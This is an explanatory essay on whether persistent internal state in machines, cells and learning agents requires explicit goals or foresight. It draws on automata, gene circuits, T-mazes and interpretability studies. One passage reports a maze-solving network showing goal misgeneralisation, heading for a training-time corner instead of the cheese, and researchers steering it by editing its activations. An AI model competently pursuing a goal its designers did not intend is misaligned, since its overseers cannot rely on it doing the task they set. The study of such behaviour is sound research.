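# Whether persistent internal state requires explicit goals or anticipation of future consequences

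## What is persistent internal state, and what is being asked about it?

Persistent internal state is a variable inside a system that carries over from one step to the next and can change how the system responds to the same input. A turnstile that locks after its hundredth visitor has it, and so does a software assistant that keeps a file of its user's preferences. Engineers, biologists and philosophers all use the idea, but they mostly call it "state" or "memory".

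Persistent internal state is a modest idea, but writers on agents often define it together with richer ones. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), for instance, uses "agency" to mean "persistent, goal-directed computation", then treats persistence and the pursuit of objectives as separate properties. If they are separate, a system might have one without the other. The question is whether any system that carries state forward must also hold a goal, predict what will happen, or choose its actions based on those predictions.

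### A machine with one bit

Automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines, supplies an exact definition. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a version called a Moore machine. It has three parts:

- a set of states X, the conditions the system can be in;
- a readout rule r: X → A, which gives an action for each state;
- an update rule u: X × S → X, which takes the present state and the present input and gives the next state.

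A is the set of possible actions and S is the set of possible inputs. On each step, the system takes an action determined by its state, receives an input, and moves to a new state. Virgo and colleagues point out that, despite the word "action", the two rules only describe how a system is coupled to its surroundings and changes over time.

Take a lamp with a single push button. It has two states, 0 and 1, so one bit is enough to store them. The readout rule is r(0) = dark and r(1) = lit. The possible inputs are "press" and "no press". A press flips the bit, so u(0, press) = 1 and u(1, press) = 0, and without a press the bit stays as it was. Four steps, starting from 0, run like this:

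| Step | State | Lamp | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | dark | press | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | lit | no press | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | lit | press | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | dark | no press | 0 |

The button presses in steps 1 and 3 are identical, but one turns the lamp on and the other turns it off, only because the bit differs.

A lamp that glows only while its button is pressed can have the same two states and the same readout rule. But its update rule is u(x, press) = 1 and u(x, no press) = 0 for every x, so its new state doesn't depend on its old one. This lamp is a reactive system, which means its output depends only on its present input (apart from the one-step delay built into a Moore machine). Having different states is therefore not enough to make a system stateful in the sense that matters here. Its update rule must also use the old state to produce the new one.

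The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, divides agents along the same line. A purely reactive agent maps the present situation straight to an action. Wooldridge's example is a thermostat that turns the heater on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is OK. An agent with state turns the environment into a percept, combines that percept with its old internal state to produce a new one, and picks an action based on the new state. Wooldridge adds that agents with state are no more powerful than agents that choose actions based on their entire history.

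State is therefore a summary of the past. The lamp doesn't need a list of every press, because all that matters is whether the number of presses was odd or even. Some summaries lose information that matters. Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* describes a household agent that buys toilet paper in bulk when stocks are low enough and the price is less than 90% of its average over the last 20 days. The agent could store all 20 prices, or it could store only an estimate of the average and move it a twentieth of the way towards the new price each day. The second method is simpler and gives more weight to recent prices, so the two methods will sometimes lead the agent to buy on different days.

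In *What is functionalism?* (1996), the philosopher Ned Block argues that a real state must satisfy counterfactuals. If the input had been different, the system would have gone into a different state, as its table of rules dictates. Without this requirement, almost anything might seem to count as a state machine under such a thin definition. Block describes a machine with the same structure as the lamp, which has two states and one input, and outputs "Odd" or "Even" according to how many signals have arrived. He argues that each state is "entirely relational". It consists in which inputs lead into the state, which lead out, and what output goes with them, so gears can realise it as well as transistors. Now suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. An observer could label the water's condition at the first shout S1 and its condition at the second S2, and claim that the bucket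 detects parity. The lamp meets Block's requirement, because it would have stayed lit if nobody had pressed the button at step 3, but no such counterfactual holds for the bucket.

### Where the state is, and how long it lasts

A system's fixed parameters are not part of its state. In the lamp, these are the wiring that makes a press flip the bit, and in a neural network they are the weights, the numbers that training sets. A network with billions of weights is still a reactive system if those weights stay constant and nothing carries over from one input to the next. During training, however, the weights change from step to step and alter the network's later responses, so on that timescale they are state.

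The environment has its own state. Virgo and colleagues model the environment as a separate machine that takes in the agent's action and returns a sensor reading. Whether a parcel is on a cart is part of the environment's state, even if it matters a great deal to what the cart should do next.

Notes stored outside the system are harder to classify. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes a cart that has to shuttle between a loading point and an unloading point but can't sense whether it is loaded. Its learning program is reactive, but it has a memory bit that it can set and clear, and that it receives as part of its input. The cart sets the bit when it sees the unloading point and drives right as long as the bit is set. When it reaches the loading point, it clears the bit and drives left. The paper compares this to tying a string around a finger.

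The cart's program alone has no internal state, but the program together with its bit does. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gives the example of a calculator whose next output depends on a mark that someone put on a magnetic tape ten minutes ago. An observer who can see the tape explains the output by what is on the tape now, while one who can't see it has to appeal to what happened ten minutes ago and will insist that the machine has memory. Ashby concludes that memory is "not a wholly objective property of a system". That seems too strong, or at least easy to over-read, because the two observers are describing different machines, one with the tape and one without, and would agree if they drew the machine's boundary in the same place. The example does show that a claim about internal state is incomplete until someone has specified that boundary.

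The boundary between an agent and its environment matters because traces in the environment can substitute for internal capacity. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple learners to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. A learner that could see a marked shortest path collected more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than a learner without the marked path did with 64. The paper formally distinguishes the agent's internal states from observations that carry information about its past, such as a folded page corner.

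Under the definition above, a variable counts as persistent if it lasts at least one step. The lamp's bit qualifies whether it lasts a second or a decade. People who build agents on language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually mean something stricter. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts only state that outlives the interaction in which the agent created it. By that test, an agent that runs once a day and consults yesterday's records has persistent state, while an agent that runs continuously but wipes everything between requests does not. Both usages are reasonable, so it helps to specify whether the state survives a step, a session or a restart.

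A record that nothing ever reads does not count as state under either usage. Ding and colleagues call it inert. Suppose the lamp also kept a tally of every press it had received, but no rule used the tally. Two lamps with the same bit and different tallies would respond identically to every future sequence of presses, so an engineer could delete the tally without changing what either lamp does. A record that the system would use in some situation that has not yet come up does count as state, because it can still change a response.

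### Goals, forward models and action by projected futures

An explicit goal is an inner variable that specifies a target, that the system uses to choose its actions, and that someone could change without changing the rest of the system. One example is the destination in a car's satellite navigator. If the driver enters another address, the navigator uses the same maps and rules to plan a route there. People also use "goal" more loosely. Wooldridge uses it for the effect that a programmer intends a procedure to have, and that intention need not appear anywhere in the program. A goal is implicit when a system reliably produces an outcome that no inner variable specifies.

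A forward model is an inner mechanism that takes a situation and a possible action and returns a predicted result. Neuroscientists use the term for brain processes that, according to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), predict the next state from the current state and a copy of the command to the muscles. A flight simulator is a familiar example outside the brain. When the user moves the stick, it computes where the aircraft would go. A common classification of agents uses the word "model" for something weaker. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) places the "model-based" agent one step above the reflex agent and glosses it with the single word "memory". Such an agent keeps a representation of the current situation but may be unable to predict how its actions would change it.

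A system adjusts its action to projected futures, or plans, when it runs its forward model on several possible actions, scores the predicted results, and takes the action that scores best. The navigator does this when it estimates the arrival time by two routes and picks the earlier. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which the agent starts from its current state and builds a tree of possible futures by alternating its own actions with the moves the environment might make. A driver who turns left because left has usually been quicker relies instead on a cached value, which is a stored score for an action, and predicts nothing at the moment of choice.

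A system can have persistent state without either of these capacities, and it can have one capacity without the other. The flight simulator, for example, has a forward model but no goal. An autopilot has an explicit goal but no forward model if it holds a boat to a stored compass bearing just by turning left when the boat points too far right and right when it points too far left.

### Four readings of the question

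Someone who asks whether persistent state requires goals or foresight may be asking only about the definition of state, in which case the answer is no. A state machine consists of a set of states, a readout rule and an update rule, none of which is a target or a prediction. Poole and Mackworth's list of what an agent's memory may hold ranges from a counter marking the agent's place in a fixed sequence of instructions, through facts and scores for actions, to desires and intentions. Memory can contain goals and models but doesn't have to. Definitions of agency are often stricter. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) rejects persistence as a sufficient mark of an agent, partly because a flame or a hurricane also persists. That condition applies to agents and doesn't change the definition of state.

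What a system needs to perform well is a separate question. The cart needs its bit because its view halfway along the track is the same whether it is loaded or empty, so a fixed response to that view would send it the same way both times. Harder tasks might require more than a bit, perhaps a forward model. Whether they do is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the tasks and on what counts as a model. Virgo and colleagues note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform their tasks with no apparent model.

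Another question is what training tends to produce. A network can develop a capacity that its task doesn't require, because the capacity happened to help. Only inspecting trained systems can show whether this has happened. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports one such inspection, of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated grid worlds. The researchers decoded a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, compared its moves with that map, and looked for plans of action in the same activity. If networks like this one do plan, that would show what training produced in them. It wouldn't show that persistent state requires planning, since the lamp stores its bit without a plan.

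The remaining reading concerns the observer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a method of prediction called the intentional stance, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* reproduces. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, observe that more or less anything can be described this way. They cite Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently describe as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham concluded that this description gains us nothing, since we already understand the mechanism. An observer may therefore ascribe a goal to the lamp, but the bit it stores doesn't require anyone to do so. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence whom Wooldridge and Jennings quote, doubted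 that such ascriptions are ever logically required, even for humans. He thought them most useful for things whose structure we know only in part, which fits a large neural network much better than a lamp.

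## Can a system keep state with neither a goal nor a forecast?

The push-button lamp stores a bit without a goal or a forecast, at least as its table of rules describes it. Real devices and living cells are a better test, because we can follow their parts and check whether a goal or a forecast helps keep the state.

### A latch, a gene circuit and a swimming cell

An electronic latch is a standard circuit for holding one bit. A simple latch consists of two NOR gates, components that output 1 only when both of their inputs are 0. Each gate takes the other's output as one input and an outside wire, called "set" or "reset", as the other:

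- P = NOR(set, Q)
- Q = NOR(reset, P)

A pulse on the set wire forces P to 0. The second gate then has two 0 inputs, so Q becomes 1. When the pulse ends, Q = 1 keeps P at 0, and P = 0 keeps Q at 1. A pulse on the reset wire does the opposite. Between pulses, the set and reset wires both carry 0, but Q may be 1 or 0, depending on which wire carried the last pulse. No wire in the circuit carries a target or a predicted value.

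Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, built a similar loop out of genes. They gave the bacterium *E. coli* two genes, each of which makes a repressor, a protein that switches the other gene off. Whichever gene is active therefore keeps the other inactive. Their model has two equations, in which u and v are the concentrations of the two repressors:

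- du/dt = α₁/(1 + v^β) − u
- dv/dt = α₂/(1 + u^γ) − v

The first term in each equation is production, which falls as the other repressor builds up, and the second is loss through breakdown and dilution. The α's are rates of production, and the exponents β and γ set how steeply repression increases with concentration. Suppose both rates are 2.5 and both exponents are 2. If u = 2 and v = 0.5, production of the first repressor is 2.5/(1 + 0.25) = 2 and production of the second is 2.5/(1 + 4) = 0.5. Production equals loss for both, so the concentrations stay the same. By symmetry, u = 0.5 and v = 2 is also stable. A third balance point has equal amounts of each, but the smallest disturbance moves the cell away from it. The equations contain only present concentrations and fixed constants.

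One of the two states also makes the cells glow green. Gardner and colleagues took a culture in the dim state and grew half of it for six hours with a chemical that disables one repressor. They then washed the cells and grew both halves in the same medium, without the chemical, for another 22 hours. The treated half kept glowing, and the untreated half stayed dim. In a related experiment, control cells whose glow depended on the chemical went dim after it was removed.

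Bacteria also have memory that nobody engineered. Many swim towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis, but a cell two thousandths of a millimetre long is too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested whether cells compare concentrations over time instead. In about a fifth of a second, they mixed *Salmonella* into a uniform solution with a higher or lower concentration of an attractant. The cells swam unusually smoothly after a rise, in some cases for minutes. After a fall, they tumbled and changed direction often, and took about 12 seconds to recover. The solution was already uniform when the researchers began watching, and cells kept at any constant concentration swam normally, so the response had to depend on the earlier concentration.

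Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how *E. coli* compares recent attractant levels with earlier ones. The cell gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative weight, and responds to the difference. If the attractant averaged 12 units over the last second, the cell will tend to swim on for longer if the earlier average was 10 than if it was 14.

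The stored variable is the level of methylation on the cell's receptors. When attractant binds to a receptor, it reduces an internal signal for tumbling. Two enzymes add and remove methyl groups on the receptors, and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes these enzymes as the basis of the cell's short-term memory. Changes in methylation lag behind changes in attractant concentration and gradually cancel their effect on the signal, so the level of methylation reflects the recent past. Segall and colleagues found that mutants without working methylation still responded to the past second but did not compare it with the seconds before.

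This mechanism doesn't specify a destination. Macnab and Koshland point out that each tumble sends the cell in a random direction, and that it climbs the gradient only because runs in good directions last longer. Reaching food is thus an implicit goal. Methylation does return the tumbling signal to a steady level, which engineers would call integral control, but that level doesn't encode a destination or a preferred concentration. The cell doesn't predict anything either. A longer run helps if the concentration keeps rising, but the cell computes only the difference between two past averages.

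The methylation level is persistent internal state whether or not we call it memory, which is partly a matter of taste. *The cognitive cell* defines memory as keeping information acquired in an organism's lifetime long enough to affect its behaviour, and reports bacterial cases lasting from seconds to more than five minutes. Macnab and Koshland put the word "memory" in quotation marks and left open whether the likeness to nervous systems was more than formal.

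### One bit in a T-maze

The latch and the toggle switch have no task to perform, but the T-maze is a task that an agent can't do reliably without memory, so it shows what a useful bit requires. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* tests learning programs on a version in which an agent starts at the west end of a corridor and sees a sign that shows where the goal will be. The agent then moves east through identical cells to a junction, where it must turn north or south. A correct turn earns a reward of 4 and a wrong one earns a reward of −0.1. The agent observes 011 or 110 at the start, 101 in the corridor and 010 at the junction.

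A reactive agent sees 010 at the junction whatever the sign showed. If it turns north with probability p, and the goal is north half the time, its chance of success is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever the value of p. *More Than Irrational* (2025) studied simulated agents with imperfect memory. In a maze of this kind, an agent with no memory learned to guess at random without exploring, while one with a 40% chance of losing its memory learned to spend longer looking at the clue.

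One stored bit, m, solves Bakker's maze. Suppose 011 means north:

| Observation | Stored bit | Action | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | either | east | 1 |
| 110 | either | east | 0 |
| 101 | m | east | m |
| 010 | 1 | north | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | south | 0 |

An agent that follows this table is right every time. It doesn't predict what lies at either end, and it doesn't compare possible turns.

The bit records a sign rather than a target, and a rule attaches a turn to that record. Flipping the bit halfway along the corridor would send the agent to the other end, as changing a target would, but the bit selects a move only when the agent sees 010. If a gust of wind carried the agent past the junction into the wrong arm, nothing in the table would detect the error or bring the agent back.

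*My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of table a free finite-memory policy. It maps an observation and a memory state to an action and a new memory state. A finite-state controller is closely related. In *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013), each node has an action attached, and each observation leads from the current node to another. Since the action depends only on the node, as in a Moore machine, the T-maze takes four nodes with this kind of controller. Two move east, one for each sign, and the other two turn north and south. Four nodes need two bits of storage, so the amount of state a task requires depends on whether the current observation can also influence the action directly.

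Meuleau and colleagues also show how an agent can learn such a controller without a model of its environment. The controller starts with adjustable probabilities for its actions and for its moves between nodes. Over many trials, the agent adjusts those probabilities to increase its reward. It can therefore both learn and act without a forward model. The method guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a controller that small adjustments can't improve.

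Learning to use even one bit of memory can be difficult. Bakker compared a table-based learner with one memory bit against LSTM, a type of neural network that carries values from step to step. The one-bit learner did worst of the three systems tested, while LSTM succeeded in all ten runs at corridor lengths up to 50. Bakker suggests this was probably because the one-bit learner had no direct way to trace a reward at the junction back to what it had stored at the start. The LSTM learner was also model-free and relied on cached values, since it learned a score for each action.

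The T-maze is a case of partial observability, since the agent can't see the one fact it needs at the junction. Meuleau and colleagues note that a reactive policy is enough for the best possible performance when an agent can observe everything relevant, but that some memory is usually necessary when it can't. In practice, though, memory doesn't always help when information is hidden. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task memory-improvable if agents do better with more information about the state, other things being roughly equal. The paper reports that several popular robot-control tasks with hidden variables aren't memory-improvable, because something other than missing information was limiting the agents.

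In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated the least memory needed to reproduce an expert's behaviour. For a T-maze with a two-way sign, the minimum is one bit at every step of the corridor, for lengths up to 80. They then trained networks to imitate the expert. The successful networks carried 1.0 to 1.5 bits along the corridor and none after the junction. With plain training, all eight runs succeeded at length 5 and five of eight succeeded at length 80.

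Li and colleagues call the corridor bit "anticipatory memory", since the agent needs it later and not for its present move. This is anticipation only in a weak sense, because the row for 101 in the table keeps the bit just by copying m to m.

An agent might also store the sign outside itself. In a wide corridor, a reactive agent could move to the north wall on seeing one sign and to the south wall on seeing the other, then use its position to choose where to turn. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) prevents this with a T-maze in which the player can't act on the cue until after a delay. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated robot arm that weighed an object and later had to act on its weight. Heavier and lighter objects came to rest in slightly different positions, and a probe could read the weight class from the robot's observations during the wait with 88.5% accuracy.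 They had to reset the object's position before they could attribute the memory to the network.

Holding a bit indefinitely isn't always enough either. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an endless T-maze, a series of corridors that each begin with a new sign. An agent that never replaced the first sign in its memory would be right only by luck from the second corridor on. The table above still works here because its first two rows overwrite the old bit.

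### Eight combinations

State, an explicit goal and a forward model can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. If they are independent, each combination should have an example.

| State | Explicit goal | Forward model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | a lamp that glows only while its button is pressed |
| yes | no | no | the latch, or the T-maze table |
| no | yes | no | a heater control that receives the desired temperature with every reading |
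| no | no | yes | a one-step flight calculator |
| yes | yes | no | an autopilot that holds a stored bearing |
| yes | no | yes | a flight simulator |
| no | yes | yes | a chess program that clears its memory after every move |
| yes | yes | yes | a satellite navigator |

The chess program is the most striking of these because it plans each move without remembering the previous ones. It receives a position, uses the rules of chess to work out where possible moves and replies would lead, scores the results and plays the best move. Its goal is explicit, since a programmer could reverse the scoring and the same search would choose moves that lead towards defeat. The program builds up a lot of temporary data during the search, so it has state within a move, but none of that data is kept for the next. This does little harm because a chessboard shows nearly everything that matters. The board doesn't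 show whether the king has already moved, which would rule out castling, or whether the same position has occurred three times, which can make the game a draw. The program must either receive those facts along with the board or store them.

A flight calculator takes an aircraft's position, speed and control settings and returns its position one second later. It doesn't rank the results or select a control setting, and it keeps nothing for the next calculation. A flight simulator can use the same rule, but it uses each result as the next starting point, so it also keeps state.

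Even when a system has both state and a forward model, the information it needs for prediction may differ from what it needs for action. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a state can be sufficient for predicting observations while lacking distinctions that affect which action is best. Bakker's maze is an extreme case. Suppose a program has to predict only the next observation as the agent walks east. It needs to count steps to know when the junction will appear, which takes six bits for 50 positions, but it doesn't need the sign, because the corridor and the junction look the same whichever way the goal lies. It could therefore predict perfectly and still choose the turn no better than chance. An agent that has to turn correctly needs the sign but not the count, so it might be unable to predict when the junction will appear.

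Li and colleagues found a similar gap in trained networks. In one of their robot tasks, an early probe revealed which of up to 512 hidden masses an object had. The mass affected how the arm moved but never the expert's choice of action. Networks trained only to imitate the expert kept at most 0.04 bits of information about the mass while grasping the object. Networks also trained to identify the mass kept up to 8.71 bits.

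The independence is limited because a goal that someone can change, and that then stays changed, has to be stored. Suppose two identical autopilots receive different bearings at noon and no further instructions. At one o'clock both are pointing due north, and one turns left while the other turns right. Their present input is the same but their responses differ, so the bearing is persistent internal state by definition. A system can avoid storing its goal only if the goal arrives with every input, as in the heater control, or is a fixed part of the program, as in the chess player. Persistent state doesn't require a goal, however, since the latch's bit can change and stay changed without specifying a target.

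### Whose goal is it?

One might object that these examples already involve goals, because engineers design latches to store bits, and Gardner and colleagues set out to build a cellular memory. Ordinary usage gives this objection some support. Wooldridge defines an agent as a system that acts autonomously to meet its "design objectives", which are somebody's goals.

But the designer's goal isn't a variable in the device. If Gardner and colleagues had decided they wanted the glowing cells dim, the cells would have kept glowing until someone heated them or added the right chemical. The goal also isn't enough to produce state. The team built six versions of the toggle switch for the same purpose, and one couldn't hold its state, probably because one of its repressors was too weak to keep its target gene off. State can also arise without a designer. Lightning can magnetise a rock that contains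 iron ore, and the rock will then attract a nail that it wouldn't have attracted before.

The same reply applies to foresight. Lusena and colleagues' search program used a model of the environment to score candidate policies, so prediction helped produce the final policy. But the policy is just a table, and it would work the same way if someone had found it by trial and error or by accident.

The bacterium is a harder case because natural selection shaped it, so it has no designer whose intentions we can set aside. Chemotaxis presumably exists because it helped ancestral cells reach food. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) observes that selection can produce designs that look purposeful without foresight or explicit goals. Hallgren's comparison of six fields also lists goal-directedness as necessary in evolutionary models, but the goal there is fitness,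 and the organisms in those models often need only simple reactive rules. Some biologists and philosophers hold that living things have goals of their own in a richer sense. Even if they are right about *E. coli*, its methylation level works by lagging a few seconds behind the concentration, and nonliving things such as rocks and latches can also hold state.

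## When is a goal represented inside a system, and when is it only seen in behaviour?

An autopilot holding a stored bearing and a bacterium climbing towards food both end up somewhere predictable, but only the autopilot has a part that an engineer can identify as determining where. Many systems are harder to classify. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett described a designer of chess software who criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing in the program explicitly represented the idea that it should get its queen out early.

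### How a program can favour its queen

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what could be happening inside such a program. The least interesting possibility is that it builds the goal while it runs. A general rule might tell it to bring out its highest-rated piece under certain conditions, which might usually hold early in the game, when the queen is that piece. Someone who searched the code for a line about queens would find nothing, but the goal would appear in the running program's memory.

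In another version, the program never represents such a goal. It considers its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest, and moves the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. Its scoring rule, which the programmer wrote with later stages of the game in mind, rewards aggressive moves. These are scarce in the opening, so the program rejects the other pieces and reaches the queen too soon.

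The tendency can also depend partly on the opponents. Suppose the program uses weak tactics to control the centre of the board, and good players respond in a way that leaves only the queen able to protect the program's knights. Cummins compares this to the directions "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". They lead to a particular house without stating its location, and they lead somewhere else if the car's owner parks on another street.

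Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that even this program believes it should deploy its queen. It represents the position on the board, but it only executes the rule, and can't reason from it or check it against evidence. Similarly, a rubber band doesn't represent a rule about stretching, but it stretches when someone pulls it. Cummins also compares a novice and an expert at repairing appliances. The novice knows that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers from this that it makes sense to check the plug. The expert just checks the plug whenever an appliance won't start. The novice is slower, and the two make different kinds of mistake.

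### A working test

Philosophers disagree about when information counts as explicit. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) describes the classical view of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, on which a distinct physical unit has to encode the information through its form, much as a printed word does. *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) puts more weight on access, and treats information as more explicit the more quickly a system can get at it. The numeral 5 therefore represents five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, at least for a reader who has to work out the root.

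Steiner thinks this approach confuses what a system contains with what it can readily use. One part of a brain might hold information in a distinct form that the other parts can't access. For a content to be explicit, Steiner requires only a distinct structure that has the function of carrying that content. The structure can share some of its parts with other structures, but if two contents share all their parts, as they can in the weights of a neural network, neither is explicit. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a middle position by keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

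For goals, a practical test can borrow from both sides:

- Can someone locate a variable inside the system that specifies the target?
- Can they change it and leave the rest of the system alone?
- Does the system then head for the new target?

The test requires both locating a variable and redirecting the system by changing it. Both are needed because a system might record a target and never use it, and rebuilding a system from scratch would also redirect it. The test is more lenient than Cummins's standard. It counts the queen instruction as explicit, because a programmer could replace "queen" with "bishop" and the program would bring its bishops out early. But it excludes the program that considers its pieces in order, because a programmer could stop that program from bringing its queen out early only by changing the order or the scoring, which would affect the rest of its play.

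A heater's dial easily qualifies as a goal representation, because turning it from 19 to 22 degrees changes one setting and the same mechanism then heats the room to 22. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating a goal representation's form (its syntax) from its meaning (its semantics). This could help because the same setting can stand for different temperatures. If the heater's thermometer reads two degrees too high, a dial set to 19 will keep the room at 17.

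Thresholds fixed in a heater's wiring are a less clear case. Suppose a heater without a dial switches on below 18 degrees and off above 20. It has persistent state, because at 19 degrees it may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. The room stays around 19, but no component has 19 as its setting. If an engineer rewired the heater to raise both thresholds by three degrees, the room would stay around 22. So the thresholds specify a target range, but in a form the heater's owner can't adjust. Explicitness therefore seems to come in degrees.

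In *Natural Intelligence for Autonomous Agents*, Balkenius describes a simple vehicle with a smell sensor on each side. Each sensor speeds up the motor on the opposite side, so a stronger smell on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the vehicle left, towards the source. Different connection strengths can make the vehicle withdraw from a smell instead. The vehicle has no separate setting for its destination, because the same connections determine both where it goes and how it gets there.

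A goal-conditioned policy is a learned rule that takes a description of a goal as an input, alongside the present situation. It represents its goal internally by design, since a user can supply a new goal without changing the network's weights. The agent may still pursue something slightly different from what the user intended. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examined an agent whose training favours states that resemble the goal in its internal representation. The agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal in this sense, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also gave every state in one room of a four-room environment the exact opposite of the goal's representation, and they concluded that designers might be able to guide agents through their representations as well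 as through rewards.

The requirement that a goal be replaceable without changing the rest of the system may be too strict, especially for animals. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that goals shape the categories an agent uses to describe the world. Someone who just wants to walk to the park can treat every route as equivalent, but if they also want coffee on the way, they have to distinguish routes that pass the café from routes that don't. If goals and categories always change together, nobody could replace a goal without changing the rest of the system, and the test would miss some real goals. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that a goal is represented than failing it is evidence that none is.

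### A maze network with a movable target

Most trained networks have no place designed to hold a goal, so researchers have to search for where a goal might be represented. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes such a search in a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this kind of maze to Evan Hubinger's 2019 suggestion that a navigation task could induce the problem.

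The network's choices were partly predictable. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, and used three distances in each maze to predict where the network would go. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese.

They then examined the network's activity about halfway through its layers, where it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. To find out whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

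Next, the team edited a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage, to mark a spot of their choosing. The network often headed for that spot and ignored the real cheese, although spots far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. Editing all eleven channels instead of one helped only slightly, raising the average probability of each move towards the target from 0.647 to 0.695 in 13-by-13 mazes. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also has cheese-tracking circuits that the team didn't find.

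Adding and subtracting the same difference in the network's activity didn't have opposite effects on its behaviour. Mini and colleagues calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity in a given maze. Subtracting that difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a similar difference that represented the top-right corner, adding it attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the network away.

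These edits may have changed the network's information about the maze rather than its goal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. On this reading, the network has a fairly explicit variable for the cheese's location, but its tendency to approach cheese is spread through its later layers. The location variable partly passes the working test. Showing that the preference for cheese also passes would require finding a variable that could make the network approach a different object.

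In either case, the network keeps no information from one move to the next, because it chooses each move from a new image of the maze. It's therefore a reactive system, even though its goal is partly explicit.

Later work suggests that such targets are harder to move in a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to decode GPT-OSS-20B's map of a grid world. The probes correctly labelled the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The researchers then replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This affected the model's choice of move only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the prompt describes the grid or just before the model's answer.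 Single-layer edits at the places where the probes had read the map didn't work. Information about a goal can evidently be readable at one point in a network without controlling behaviour from there.

### Making the food unpleasant

Psychologists have long run a version of this test on animals, called outcome devaluation. They change how much an animal values an outcome, rather than editing a goal inside its brain, and see whether the animal still works for that outcome.

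Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The researchers then paired the earned food with illness for one group, which gave those rats an aversion to it. The control group acquired an aversion to the free food instead.

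Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. They couldn't have learned during this test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because it led to nothing. Illness alone couldn't explain the difference, since both groups had been through it, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have combined two lessons, that pressing the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad.

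In Adams (1982), some rats earned food with 100 lever presses before the devaluation and others with 500. The rats trained with 100 presses then pressed less for the devalued food, while those trained with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had kept its value. Psychologists call behaviour a habit when devaluing its reward doesn't reduce it.

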